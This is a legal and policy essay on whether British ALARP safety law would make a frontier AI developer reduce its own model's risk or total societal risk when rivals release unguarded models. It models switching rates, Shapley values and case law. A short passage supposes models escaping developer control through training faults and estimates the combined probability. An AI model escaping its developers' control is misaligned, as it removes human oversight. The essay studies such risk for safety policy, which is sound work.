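# Own-undertaking risk and total societal risk: which one must an AI developer reduce?

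## The duty to reduce risk and the question rivals raise

British health and safety law requires a business to reduce the risks it creates to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The business must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be far out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Mines and nuclear power stations have worked to this test for decades, and some writers on AI safety now propose it for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Unlike mine owners, these developers face the difficulty that a person refused by one company's model may get the same help from another's, because several companies offer models of similar ability.

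Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. It plans to add a misuse filter, a separate program that reads every request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. The filter slows the model down, needs staff to maintain it, and turns away some vaccine researchers with legitimate questions. A month before the release, a rival puts out a model of about the same ability with no such filter. Someone at the company asks whether it still has to use its own filter, since anyone the filter stops can go to the rival.

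In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) similarly ask why a company would spend time and money on mitigations that do not make the world appreciably safer. They had published safety frameworks in mind. By October 2025, the frameworks of at least six developers explicitly or implicitly left room for comparison with rivals' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) links this practice to a possible collective weakening of standards. Williams and colleagues grant that the reasoning for such comparisons has intuitive appeal, but they find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

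The airline comparison shows how strange the argument would sound in another industry, but it is less conclusive than it seems. Good maintenance protects an airline's passengers whatever happens on other airlines' planes, while a misuse filter protects the public only from attackers who do not then succeed with another model.

### The duty and the test of gross disproportion

The general duty comes from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health and safety of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards people the employer doesn't employ but whom its undertaking, meaning its business, may affect. Section 3 is the relevant section for frontier AI, because most victims of a weapon or a cyberattack would be members of the public. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much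 of this law, treats "so far as is reasonably practicable" and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as the same test.

The courts had given the phrase its meaning 25 years before the Act, in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A mineworker's widow had sued his employer. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, the passages along which miners moved underground. An owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach (CASCAIDr, 2017). Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner was excused if the two were in gross disproportion, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

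This differs from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, in which a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth would fail. Under ALARP, the presumption is that the business that owes the duty will adopt the measure, and it can avoid doing so only by showing gross disproportion. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people obviously is not. There is no formula for the cases in between, but HSE holds that the larger the initial risk, the further the cost may exceed the benefit before a business can refuse. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which considerations determine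 whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of ten, a figure from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station.

Most of the time, nobody does this sum. HSE's inspectors instead compare a firm's precautions with "good practice", meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. A precaution does not count as good practice just because other firms use it. HSE tells its staff that a demanding standard at a few employers does not become the legal standard just because they have adopted it. By the same logic, a rival that drops its filter does not lower the standard for everyone else.

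New technology often has no recognised good practice. HSE then expects the duty holder to follow whatever good practice does apply, ask what more it could do, and compare the remaining risk, from first principles, with the sacrifice that further measures would require. A misuse filter on a frontier model would fall into this category, so the developer in the opening case has to decide for itself which risks to count in the comparison.

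This weighing applies only up to a certain level of risk, called the tolerability limit. Above it, HSE regards a risk as unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits, and the business must reduce the risk or stop the activity.

### Two readings of the risk on the scale

On the own-undertaking reading, the developer estimates the harm that would be done through its own model with and without the filter, and asks whether the filter's cost is grossly disproportionate to the difference. The rival's release has little effect on this comparison. It may draw some dangerous users away from the developer's model, which leaves less harm for the filter to prevent, but the developer does not subtract the harm that blocked users go on to do elsewhere from the filter's benefit.

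On the total-risk reading, the developer weighs the same cost against the reduction in total societal risk, which is the risk to people from all developers' models combined. That reduction is small if most of the people the filter blocks do the same harm with the rival's model instead. The cost of a filter that was plainly worth having last month may now be grossly disproportionate to the reduction, even though the filter works as well as before.

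Both readings accept the *Edwards* test as it stands, and the case does not settle which is correct. Securing the roof of a coal mine reduces the risk in that mine and the total risk to miners by the same amount, because a miner protected in one colliery does not then die under a bad roof in another. The court therefore had no reason to ask which risk it was measuring. The two reductions differ only where the harm that one business prevents can move to another.

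HSE's guidance leaves a similar gap. It allows a business to relax its controls when evidence shows that a hazard poses significantly less risk than previously thought, provided that the new arrangements still keep the risk ALARP. A developer that favours the total-risk reading could offer the rival's release as such evidence, since its own model now adds less to the danger people face. The obvious reply is that the release changed the model's surroundings but revealed nothing new about the model itself, which has the same capabilities as before.

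Writers on AI usually distinguish absolute risk, which is the whole amount, from marginal risk, which is the difference from a baseline state of the world chosen for comparison. Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use, including what a human could do unaided, the models available in a fixed past year, and the company's own previous model. They consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure, partly because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk. But they object to using a competitor's current model as the baseline, because the competitor can then change the result by releasing a riskier model. A developer can therefore reject the total-risk reading and still measure marginal risk, as long as it picks a baseline that its rivals cannot change.

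### Two meanings of "societal risk"

British safety guidance already uses the phrase "societal risk" in a different sense. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the regulator makes decisions, distinguishes individual concerns from societal concerns. Individual concerns are about how a hazard affects people and their families, while societal concerns are about hazards that could provoke a political response, such as railway travel and nuclear power. "Societal risk" is the type of societal concern that arises when a single event could kill many people. ONR uses the term in the same way, and its numerical target covers accidents that could cause 100 or more deaths, immediately or eventually.

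The definition depends on the number of victims in one event, regardless of how many businesses create the danger. A chemical works next to a housing estate would carry societal risk in this sense even if no other chemical works existed. Total societal risk, by contrast, is the combined danger from every developer's models, and much of it could consist of harms to one person at a time, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

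HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, a circular on sites that handle dangerous substances in bulk, quotes guidance that judgments of gross disproportion should reflect societal risk. The circular explains societal risk as "large numbers of people being killed in one go", and it is addressed to inspectors assessing what the operator of one site has written about the accidents that could happen there. A reader who confuses this with total societal risk could mistake the guidance for official support for the total-risk reading. The guidance makes an operator spend more when its own plant could cause a disaster. Applied to AI, it would count against dropping the filter, since a biological attack could kill many people at once.

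HSE does look beyond the single firm in one respect. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, it states that the boundaries it applies when assessing and regulating risks are generally much broader than those it expects duty holders to apply when complying with the law. This suggests the combined danger from a whole industry is more naturally the regulator's responsibility than any one company's. But HSE was writing about workplace hazards in 2001 and was not considering this question.

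### Whether the duty reaches AI developers

Nothing in the Act exempts AI. HSE points out in its current statement on AI that the law sets goals without prescribing methods, and therefore applies whatever technology a business uses. The remit it describes is mostly about AI in the workplace. It covers the use of AI where that affects health and safety at work, and AI in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and products for workplaces. The minutes of HSE's board (2026) likewise record that duty holders must manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from using AI. The statement also refers to AI that affects HSE's "role to protect people and places", which might extend beyond workplaces, but HSE does not mention the release of a model to the public. It plans new guidance during 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI.

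Section 3 arguably covers the release of a model. HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* lists three conditions: the duty holder is an employer or self-employed person, there is a risk to someone else's health or safety, and that risk comes from the conduct of the duty holder's undertaking. A company that sells access to a model is an employer, and selling access is its business. The link between that business and the harm is doubtful. HSE's concerns include the escape of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, where the laboratory's own work puts people in danger. The link is less direct when a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, because the stranger has to choose to do it. Another difficulty is that HSE regulates work activities in Great Britain, while many frontier developers do most of their work in other countries.

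No known HSE enforcement action or court judgment has applied the duty to the release of an AI model. Until one does, the claim that a frontier developer must reduce its risks ALARP is an argument by analogy about what a sound safety duty would demand, not a statement of what British law has been held to require. HSE is also reviewing the guidelines it wrote in 2001 to explain the ALARP test to inspectors, although it says it does not intend to change the principles of its framework for judging which risks are tolerable.

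### Why writers on AI safety borrow ALARP

ALARP has entered discussions of frontier AI mainly through the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. They argue that the AI versions use the name but omit much of the method, including managing risk from the start of design until the system is retired.

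ALARP is one of the tools Feakins and colleagues want to bring to AI, because of how it handles extreme harms. A conventional risk assessment combines the probability of an accident with its severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity looks infinite, so no level of risk would ever be low enough. They think ALARP eases this problem because it lets the risk owner stop reducing risk and deploy the system once the effort of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

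That is only partly right. If the severity were infinite, any measure that lowered the probability at all would have infinite value, and no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to it. ALARP helps only when someone is willing to assign the harm a finite size or to judge the matter without numbers. It does offer a way to decide about one safeguard at a time without first proving that the whole system is safe.

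ALARP is also attractive because it is demanding but possible to meet. The European Commission's original proposal for the EU's AI Act would have obliged providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that nobody can apply those words literally, and that in practice a vague notion of the state of the art would determine how much risk people had to bear. ALARP at least makes the weighing of cost against risk explicit, and it has been used for decades. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the test to neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical engineering. There, however, the duty holder is the organisation that relies on a model's output, so the question of a rival's release does not arise.

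The nuclear analogy has a weak point when applied to the filter in the opening case, because ONR does not use its ALARP framework for security decisions. ONR considers that the threat from a thief or saboteur, an "intelligent adversary" who plans, does not lend itself to numerical estimates in the way that many safety risks do. It bases security decisions on qualitative judgments, including how attractive and vulnerable each possible target is. The filter also guards against people who can adapt, in this case by trying another model after a refusal. Estimates of how often equipment fails do not show how many of those people would switch, and the total-risk reading cannot give an answer without that number.

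## Own risk, total risk and marginal contribution in numbers

How much the two readings differ depends on how much of the blocked harm attackers go on to do with another model. Ransomware attacks on hospitals are a better example for working this out than a biological attack, which may never happen, because they already occur and are easier to count. In these attacks, criminals break into hospital computers and lock the staff out until someone pays, and some patients die as a result.

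Suppose attackers who use unguarded AI models against hospitals cause H = 10 deaths a year, and they could not have caused these deaths without AI. A share q of that harm is done through the developer's own model. The developer is considering a safeguard that would block a share b = 90% of the harm done through its model. The switching rate s is the share of the blocked harm that attackers then do with someone else's model.

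Without the safeguard, the developer's own-undertaking risk is Hq deaths a year. The safeguard blocks Hqb of these, but attackers still cause Hqbs of the blocked deaths with other models. The benefit on each reading is therefore:

- Deaths averted on the own-undertaking reading = Hqb
- Deaths averted on the total-risk reading = Hqb(1 − s)

The second quantity is the net risk reduction. It equals the first if nobody switches, and it is zero if s is 1, however good the safeguard is.

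All four inputs are assumptions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, contrasts frontier AI with other safety-critical industries, which have well-established methods for estimating the probability of accidents. Ten deaths a year is, however, a realistic order of magnitude for ransomware as a whole. ThreatDown's *ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly* quotes an estimate that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021, or roughly 7 to 11 a year. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?*, compared attacked hospitals with others in the same state. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, about a fifth, although the result was only marginally significant. The abstract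 of the later journal version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), puts the rise at 34–38%.

Most of those attacks predate today's AI models, so they don't show how many deaths AI is responsible for now. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers a 2026 poll in which 84% of victims said attackers had used AI. A poll of victims can't show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

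### What a rival changes

If the developer has no rival, all the harm involves its model, and blocked attackers have no other model to switch to. The safeguard then averts 10 × 1 × 0.9 = 9 deaths a year on both readings.

Now a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguard, and half the attackers move to it of their own accord. The developer's share q falls to 0.5, and its own-undertaking risk falls from 10 deaths to 5. On the own-undertaking reading, its safeguard averts 4.5 of those 5 deaths. If the switching rate is 0.8, attackers still cause 3.6 of those 4.5 deaths with the rival's model, so the net risk reduction is only 0.9. Total deaths at the hospitals fall from 10 to 9.1, of which 0.5 come through the developer's model and 8.6 through the rival's.

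The table adds two further combinations, to separate the effect of attackers leaving from the effect of their being able to leave.

| Situation | q | s | Deaths averted, own-undertaking reading | Deaths averted, total-risk reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rival | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Rival draws half the attackers, but blocked attackers give up | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rival draws half the attackers, and most blocked harm moves to it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
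| Rival draws nobody until the safeguard blocks them | 1 | 0.8 | 9 | 1.8 |

In the last row, every attacker still uses the developer's model after the rival's release, so the developer's own-undertaking risk is still 10 deaths a year. The rival's model nevertheless lowers the net risk reduction from 9 to 1.8, just by being available to blocked attackers. A rival lowers the developer's own-undertaking risk only if it draws misuse away from the developer's model.

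A developer would have to prove different things under the two readings. On the own-undertaking reading, it can claim a smaller benefit from its safeguard only if it shows that misuse of its own model has fallen, and it may have relevant usage records. On the total-risk reading, it needs the switching rate, which depends on facts about people who have left its service, such as whether they know of the rival's model and can get it to work.

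The switching rate could exceed 1. If blocked attackers move to a model that they can run privately, where no company can notice them and cut them off halfway, they might do more harm than they would have done on the developer's model. With s = 1.2, the formula gives 4.5 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.9, so the safeguard would cause about one additional death a year, although the developer's own figures would still show 4.5 deaths averted.

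### When a rival makes the total larger

So far H has stayed at 10, as if a fixed group of attackers were choosing between suppliers. But a new model may also bring in new attackers. The rival's model might be free, for example, or work in a language that the developer's model handles badly.

Suppose the rival's release raises H from 10 to 15, and newcomers using the rival's model cause all five extra deaths. The developer's share falls from 1 to two thirds, but its own-undertaking risk is still 15 × 2/3 = 10 deaths. Its safeguard still averts 9 deaths under the own-undertaking reading. A developer that looked only at its share of misuse would wrongly conclude that its model had become less dangerous.

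The rival's model can also make the developer's model more harmful. Williams and colleagues think a second risky model probably gives bad actors some additional benefit, because models may have complementary strengths. An attacker might write convincing emails with one and find a way through the hospital's defences with the other. Suppose each model causes five deaths on its own, and attackers who need both cause two more. The total is 12 deaths, and each model contributes to seven. Adding the two own-undertaking risks gives 14, because the two joint deaths are counted twice. Own-undertaking risks add up to the total only if each attack depends on a single model.

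The developer's own-undertaking risk also depends on the rival's safety measures. If the rival installs a filter and the developer doesn't, the attackers it blocks may switch to the developer's model. Suppose five deaths occur through each model, and the rival's filter blocks 90% of its share. The attackers responsible for those 4.5 deaths could all move to the developer's model, raising its own-undertaking risk from 5 to 9.5. On the own-undertaking reading, the developer's case for installing a filter would then be almost twice as strong, even though the developer has changed nothing.

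### Two safeguards that each avert nothing

A model's marginal contribution is total societal risk with the model in the world, minus total societal risk without it. In the case with q = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the total is 10 deaths. If the developer withdrew its model, and its users switched at the same rate as blocked attackers do, four of its five deaths would still happen and the total would be 9. The model's marginal contribution is 1 death, while its own-undertaking risk is 5. Installing the safeguard instead would cut the marginal contribution from 1 to 0.1, which is the net risk reduction of 0.9.

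Marginal contributions can give odd results when attackers switch freely. Suppose developers A and B have no safeguards, each has half the attackers, and s is 1. If only A installs a safeguard, all its blocked attackers succeed with B's model and ten people still die. The same happens if only B installs one, so neither safeguard averts any deaths on its own.

If both developers install a safeguard, the number of deaths depends on what blocked attackers do next. Assume each tries the other model once and then gives up, and that the second safeguard is as likely to stop them as the first. Then 10% of the original harm gets through on the first attempt and another 9% on the second, because a tenth of the 90% blocked at first then succeeds. Attackers therefore cause 1.9 deaths, and the two safeguards together avert 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1.

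The 8.1 figure depends on both assumptions. If attackers could make ten attempts in all, each with the same independent 10% chance of success, the safeguards would avert only about 3.5 deaths. But if the two filters blocked exactly the same attacks, switching would be useless and the pair would avert 9 deaths.

Each developer's marginal contribution in the unguarded case is also zero, because if either withdrew its model, everyone would use the other. The two contributions therefore add up to zero, although the total is ten deaths. This problem is familiar in law. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses two people who carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Under the usual "but-for" test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without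 it, so neither person caused the loss. Ferey and Dehez conclude that a person's marginal contribution can be zero even when their overall contribution is not.

The problem affects behaviour as well as blame. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, imagine two firms that can pollute a river. If one pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth one unit of money, and clean production costs each firm 49. Both firms should stay clean, since that costs 98 and saves 100. But when both pollute, each firm's marginal contribution is only 30. If the law makes each firm pay only for its marginal contribution, a firm that expects the other to pollute will prefer paying 30 to spending 49. A firm that expects the other to stay clean will spend 49 to avoid paying 70. The firms can therefore settle into both polluting or both staying clean.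 Lando and Schweizer prove that the bad outcome can arise if and only if the marginal contributions add up to less than the total harm.

The two AI developers are in a similar position if they follow the total-risk reading. While both have safeguards, each has a strong reason to keep its own, because removing it would cause 8.1 extra deaths. Once one developer removes its safeguard, the other's no longer prevents any deaths, so the second developer can remove it without increasing the total. Neither then has a reason to be the first to restore its safeguard.

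Measuring each release against the models already on the market hides part of this. If A releases its unguarded model first, it adds ten deaths. B then releases an equivalent model and adds none. The two figures add up to the total only because A's includes all ten deaths, and they would swap if B had released first. When each release adds a little risk, every developer can report a small increase while the total keeps rising. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome when developers use a baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

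### Sharing out the total with the Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the parties that produce it. The parties join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the result when it joins. A party's Shapley value is its average credit across all possible joining orders.

For two unguarded models with s = 1, the first model adds 10 deaths and the second adds none. Each developer is first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 5 deaths, and together they account for all 10. The same method can divide credit for safeguards. The first safeguard averts no deaths and the second averts 8.1, so each developer gets credit for 4.05.

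With more parties, it is easier to go through the possible groups than the orders. Write v(S) for the harm that would occur if only the members of group S had acted, |S| for the number of members, and n for the number of parties overall. Party i's Shapley value is then

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where the sum runs over every group that includes i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to that group, and the first is the proportion of orders in which i joins just after the group's other members.

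Ferey and Dehez apply this to three firms that poison a salmon pond. The fish die once the chemicals exceed 75 units. Firm 1 pours in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. Firm 1 and either of the others can kill the fish, but firms 2 and 3 can't without firm 1, so only firm 1 is a cause under the but-for test. The firms can act in six possible orders. Firm 1 takes the pond past the threshold in four of them, and each of the others does so in one. Firm 1 therefore bears two thirds of the damage and the others a sixth each.

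They also cite a harder example from asbestos litigation. Twenty-one defendants each exposed a worker to 5 units, and 100 units were enough to cause lung cancer. Each defendant can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without its 5 units. Because the defendants are interchangeable, the Shapley value assigns each a share of one twenty-first.

The argument for this rule is that no other rule has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the whole harm, a party that never changes the result bears nothing, interchangeable parties bear equal shares, and dividing two harms one at a time gives each party the same total as dividing them together.

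The Shapley value also solves the problem of the polluted river. A firm adds 70 dead fish if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 50. That is slightly more than the 49 it would spend on clean production, so each firm is better off producing cleanly, whatever it expects the other to do. Lando and Schweizer show that the rule generally gives the right incentives when the parties act simultaneously.

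The Shapley value differs from own-undertaking risk, even though both come to 5 deaths when the two developers are equal. Suppose eight of the ten deaths come through A's model and two through B's. The own-undertaking risks are then 8 and 2, but the Shapley values are still 5 and 5, because with s = 1 either model alone would have led to all ten deaths. Someone who thinks A deserves more of the blame would have to add weights. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a weighted version corresponds to a two-step approach in American legal guidance, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

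The rule is hard to use for an ALARP judgment because it requires an estimate of the harm for every possible group of developers, and ten developers form 1,023 groups. Ferey and Dehez designed their version for a court that already knows the damage, whereas a developer deciding on a safeguard has to estimate harm that hasn't happened yet. Neither reading of ALARP uses the Shapley value as it stands. But it does show that one can credit a developer for its part in a joint reduction without claiming that its safeguard achieved the reduction alone.

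### When many developers divide the same risk

Own-undertaking figures can also mislead. In the hospital example, the own-undertaking figure counts 4.5 deaths as averted by the safeguard, although 3.6 of those patients die anyway. If s were 1, the figure would still be 4.5, even though the safeguard would save nobody.

Another fault appears when many businesses contribute to the same harm. Suppose 100,000 patients a year are exposed to these attacks and ten die, so each patient's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. If one developer's model accounts for all the attacks, that developer's own-undertaking risk to each patient is also 1 in 10,000. If the attacks are spread evenly over ten developers, each imposes a risk of only 1 in 100,000, but the patient's total risk is still 1 in 10,000. A regulator that checked each developer separately against a limit between those two figures would pass all ten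 without making patients any safer.

The division also affects the weighing of costs. A single developer's safeguard would avert nine deaths. With ten developers, each safeguard averts 0.9 on the own-undertaking reading. If each safeguard costs as much as the single developer's would have, the cost per death averted is ten times higher. A measure that was clearly required of one company could then become grossly disproportionate for all ten, depending on the initial cost. One company could produce the same effect on paper by dividing its business among ten subsidiaries.

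Someone who can see all ten figures can correct for this by adding them, provided each attack uses only one model. Adding marginal contributions doesn't correct for it, because in the two-developer case each contribution is zero and so the total is also zero.

### Failures that do not depend on attackers

Switching matters in the hospital example because the attacker can do the same harm with either model. Some AI risks don't shift to another model when a developer reduces them. For example, if a model might escape its developer's control because of a fault in its training, fixing that fault doesn't make a rival's model more likely to escape.

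Suppose two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing such an event in a year. The chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%. Without the second model it would be 1%, so the second model's marginal contribution is 0.99 percentage points. Its own-undertaking risk is 1%, so the two readings give almost the same answer, and its developer can hardly use the rival's equally dangerous model as an excuse.

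In general, if the first model's chance of failure is p₁ and the second's is p₂, the second adds p₂(1 − p₁). The subtraction removes the years in which both would have failed. It is negligible for small risks but can be large for big ones. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argued that, with between three and ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter replied with a scenario where the risks are large. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, the first AI to reach that level decides the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that it is not safe. One developer alone gives a 72% chance of catastrophe, two give 86.4%, and three give 89.28%. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, far less than a third of the total. The post's author accepted the correction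 and noted that the original estimate is more accurate when the risk is smaller.

Independence is also an assumption, and the same author points out that developers use similar technology, so their risks are correlated. If both models had the same flaw and always failed in the same years, the chance of at least one event would be 1% and the second model would add nothing. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, in which case the second model could add more than its own 1%. To claim that its marginal contribution to this kind of risk is small, a developer would therefore need evidence that its model would cause a catastrophe only when a rival's model would have caused one anyway.

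## What British health and safety law makes a business answer for

Section 3(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to "conduct his undertaking" so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, people outside its workforce are not "thereby exposed to risks" to their health or safety. The section mentions neither total risk nor marginal contributions. Breaking this duty is a crime, so most of the case law comes from prosecutions, usually after a death or an injury. None of the leading judgments concerns a danger that a competitor would have created anyway, but they settle what most of the section's phrases mean, and that limits what a developer could argue in court about its rivals.

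### "Conduct his undertaking"

The leading judgment on this phrase is *R v Associated Octel*. In June 1990, Octel's chemical plant at Ellesmere Port was shut for maintenance, and an outside firm was repairing the lining of a tank. One of the firm's workers was cleaning the lining with acetone from an old paint bucket when his light bulb broke and ignited the vapour, burning him badly. Octel argued that it had no right to control how an independent contractor worked, so the injury did not come from the way Octel conducted its own undertaking.

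The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld Octel's conviction. The Independent's *Law Report* (1996) explains that Lord Hoffmann thought Octel had confused liability for someone else's wrong with a duty of its own, which is what section 3 imposes. Octel's undertaking was running a chemical plant, and having the tank repaired was part of running it. Octel therefore had to insist on whatever reasonably practicable precautions the repair needed. Whether an activity is part of an undertaking is a question of fact, normally for a jury.

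A lower court had taken a narrower view in 1994. In *RMC Roadstone Products Ltd v Jester*, it set aside a conviction because the opportunity to control an activity was not enough to make it part of an employer's undertaking. The employer had to actually control the activity or have a duty to. The Lords doubted that decision in *Octel*, but HSE tells its staff that a duty holder's ability to control working conditions and the place of work is very important, though not decisive in every case.

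A frontier developer's undertaking plainly includes selling access to a model and deciding which requests the model will answer. A rival's model falls outside that undertaking on either view of control. *Octel* extends an undertaking to work that a business commissions for its own purposes, but the developer has not commissioned the rival's work, cannot set conditions for it and has no duty to supervise it.

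An attack on a hospital isn't part of the developer's undertaking either, but section 3 doesn't require the harmful act to be part of it. The prosecution has to show that the way the business operates exposes people to a risk, and someone else may commit the act that hurts them.

### "Risks"

Hansard (1989), the record of debates and answers in Parliament, records that the Science Museum in London faced charges after an inspection of its water cooling plant. The concern was legionella bacteria, which can cause a deadly pneumonia in people who breathe in contaminated droplets. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove an actual danger to passers-by, not just that bacteria might have escaped into the air. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). Lord Justice Steyn held that "risks" ordinarily means a possibility of danger,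 and that the museum's narrower meaning would make the section much harder to enforce.

A developer could therefore break the duty before anyone had misused its model. This is essential for biological weapons, because waiting for proof of harm would defeat the purpose of the law.

The Court of Appeal set a lower limit in *R v Porter* (2008). The defendant was the headmaster of a private school with two playgrounds on different levels, joined by a flight of brick steps. A three-year-old jumped down the steps, fell and hurt his head. He caught MRSA in hospital and died. A jury convicted the headmaster under section 3(1) for leaving the child exposed to the risk of falling.

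The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. According to the law report in Estates Gazette, the judges held that the prosecution must prove a real risk, as opposed to a fanciful or hypothetical one. No single test separates the two, but some facts are important. In this case, nobody could fault how the steps were built, and in the headmaster's 29 years at the school many children had used them without supervision and without an accident. The judges also said that if a risk is part of everyday life, that is relevant to whether the defendant's conduct exposed the injured person to it.

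The House of Lords approved *Porter* later that year in *R v Chargot*, but Lord Hope called *Porter* an exceptional case. He said the Act covers "material" risks and is not meant to create an environment free of all risk. In *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), the Court of Appeal explained that a material risk is any risk that is neither trivial nor fanciful. The prosecution does not have to prove that a reasonable company would have noticed it.

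Under *EGS*, foreseeability was also irrelevant to whether a risk exists. The Court of Appeal relaxed this rule in *R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011), after a Supreme Court decision on an older factory statute. Juries may now consider whether anyone could have foreseen the danger. The general kind of injury must be foreseeable, such as a sweet-making machine crushing a worker, but the chain of events that led to it need not be. Lord Justice Hughes said the sections impose "a duty on employers to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". A developer that tests its models for help with cyberattacks before releasing them could hardly call such attacks unforeseeable.

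### "Thereby exposed"

The word "thereby" in section 3 links the exposure to the employer's own undertaking, so the employer must answer only for danger that comes from its business. It is less clear how strong that link must be.

*EGS* arose from the death of a nine-year-old boy at the entrance to a block of flats. The gates had a button on the inner side of a brick pillar for people leaving on foot. The boy leaned through the 160-millimetre gap between gate and pillar and pressed the button, and the opening gate crushed him. EGS had fitted the parts that made the gates work electronically. The trial judge stopped the section 3 case against it, partly because he saw no sufficient connection between the company's conduct and the accident.

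The Court of Appeal let the prosecution resume. It held that the prosecution did not have to prove that EGS caused the accident, only that it had exposed people to a risk. A button that a child could reach from the street was enough evidence of risk to give EGS a case to answer. The main contractor and the firm that made the gates were also charged, each for its own undertaking, but their involvement did not remove EGS's duty.

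*Tangerine* involved a more direct attempt to blame an outsider. The second of the two appeals heard together came from Veolia, a waste company whose workers were picking litter beside a dual carriageway. A colleague was driving a van slowly behind an agency worker who was on foot. When the van pulled partly into the traffic lane to get round a post, a lorry hit it from behind, and the van killed the agency worker. McManus and Balysz (2011) report in *Sweet tangerine* that Veolia argued that the risk came from a member of the public's negligent driving, over which it had no control.

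The court upheld Veolia's conviction. In *Controlled risks*, Veal, whose firm represented some of the parties, distinguishes the cause of the accident, which may have been bad driving, from the cause of the risk, which was sending people to work next to fast traffic. Veal adds that one person's duty can exist alongside another's. By analogy, a developer could not escape liability under section 3 merely because the attacker, or a rival whose model the attacker also used, contributed to the harm.

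Even after these decisions, "thereby" can still be read in two ways in the AI case. A developer could treat it as a but-for test, under which its conduct exposes the public only if the public would otherwise have been safe. Under this test, if a rival's model already offered the same help, the developer's release would expose nobody to anything new. On the other reading, the developer exposes people to risk if a real danger reaches them through its business, whatever else endangers them.

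The second reading fits the judgments better. Under a but-for test of exposure, two firms that independently created the same danger could both escape liability, because each could argue that the other would have exposed people to it anyway, as with the two fires that merge and burn down a house. That result would fit poorly with the Court of Appeal's concern in *Science Museum* to keep the section enforceable. But the judges in *EGS* and *Tangerine* rejected arguments about what caused an accident, not an exposure. The prosecution in *Tangerine* accepted that section 3 requires a link between the undertaking and the risk. No leading judgment decides whether that link exists when the same people would have faced the same risk without the defendant.

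### The danger as part of everyday life

A developer's best legal argument comes from *Porter*. Suppose five companies offer models that can write working ransomware. A hospital patient is then at risk whatever any one of them does, much as a child who uses steps is always at some risk of falling. The developer would argue that this danger is now part of everyday life and that its own release does not expose the patient to it.

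This defence would be valuable because it applies early. If the defendant's conduct did not expose anyone to a real risk, the court never considers whether the defendant took reasonable precautions, so the developer wouldn't have to show that a filter cost too much or produce any figures for switching.

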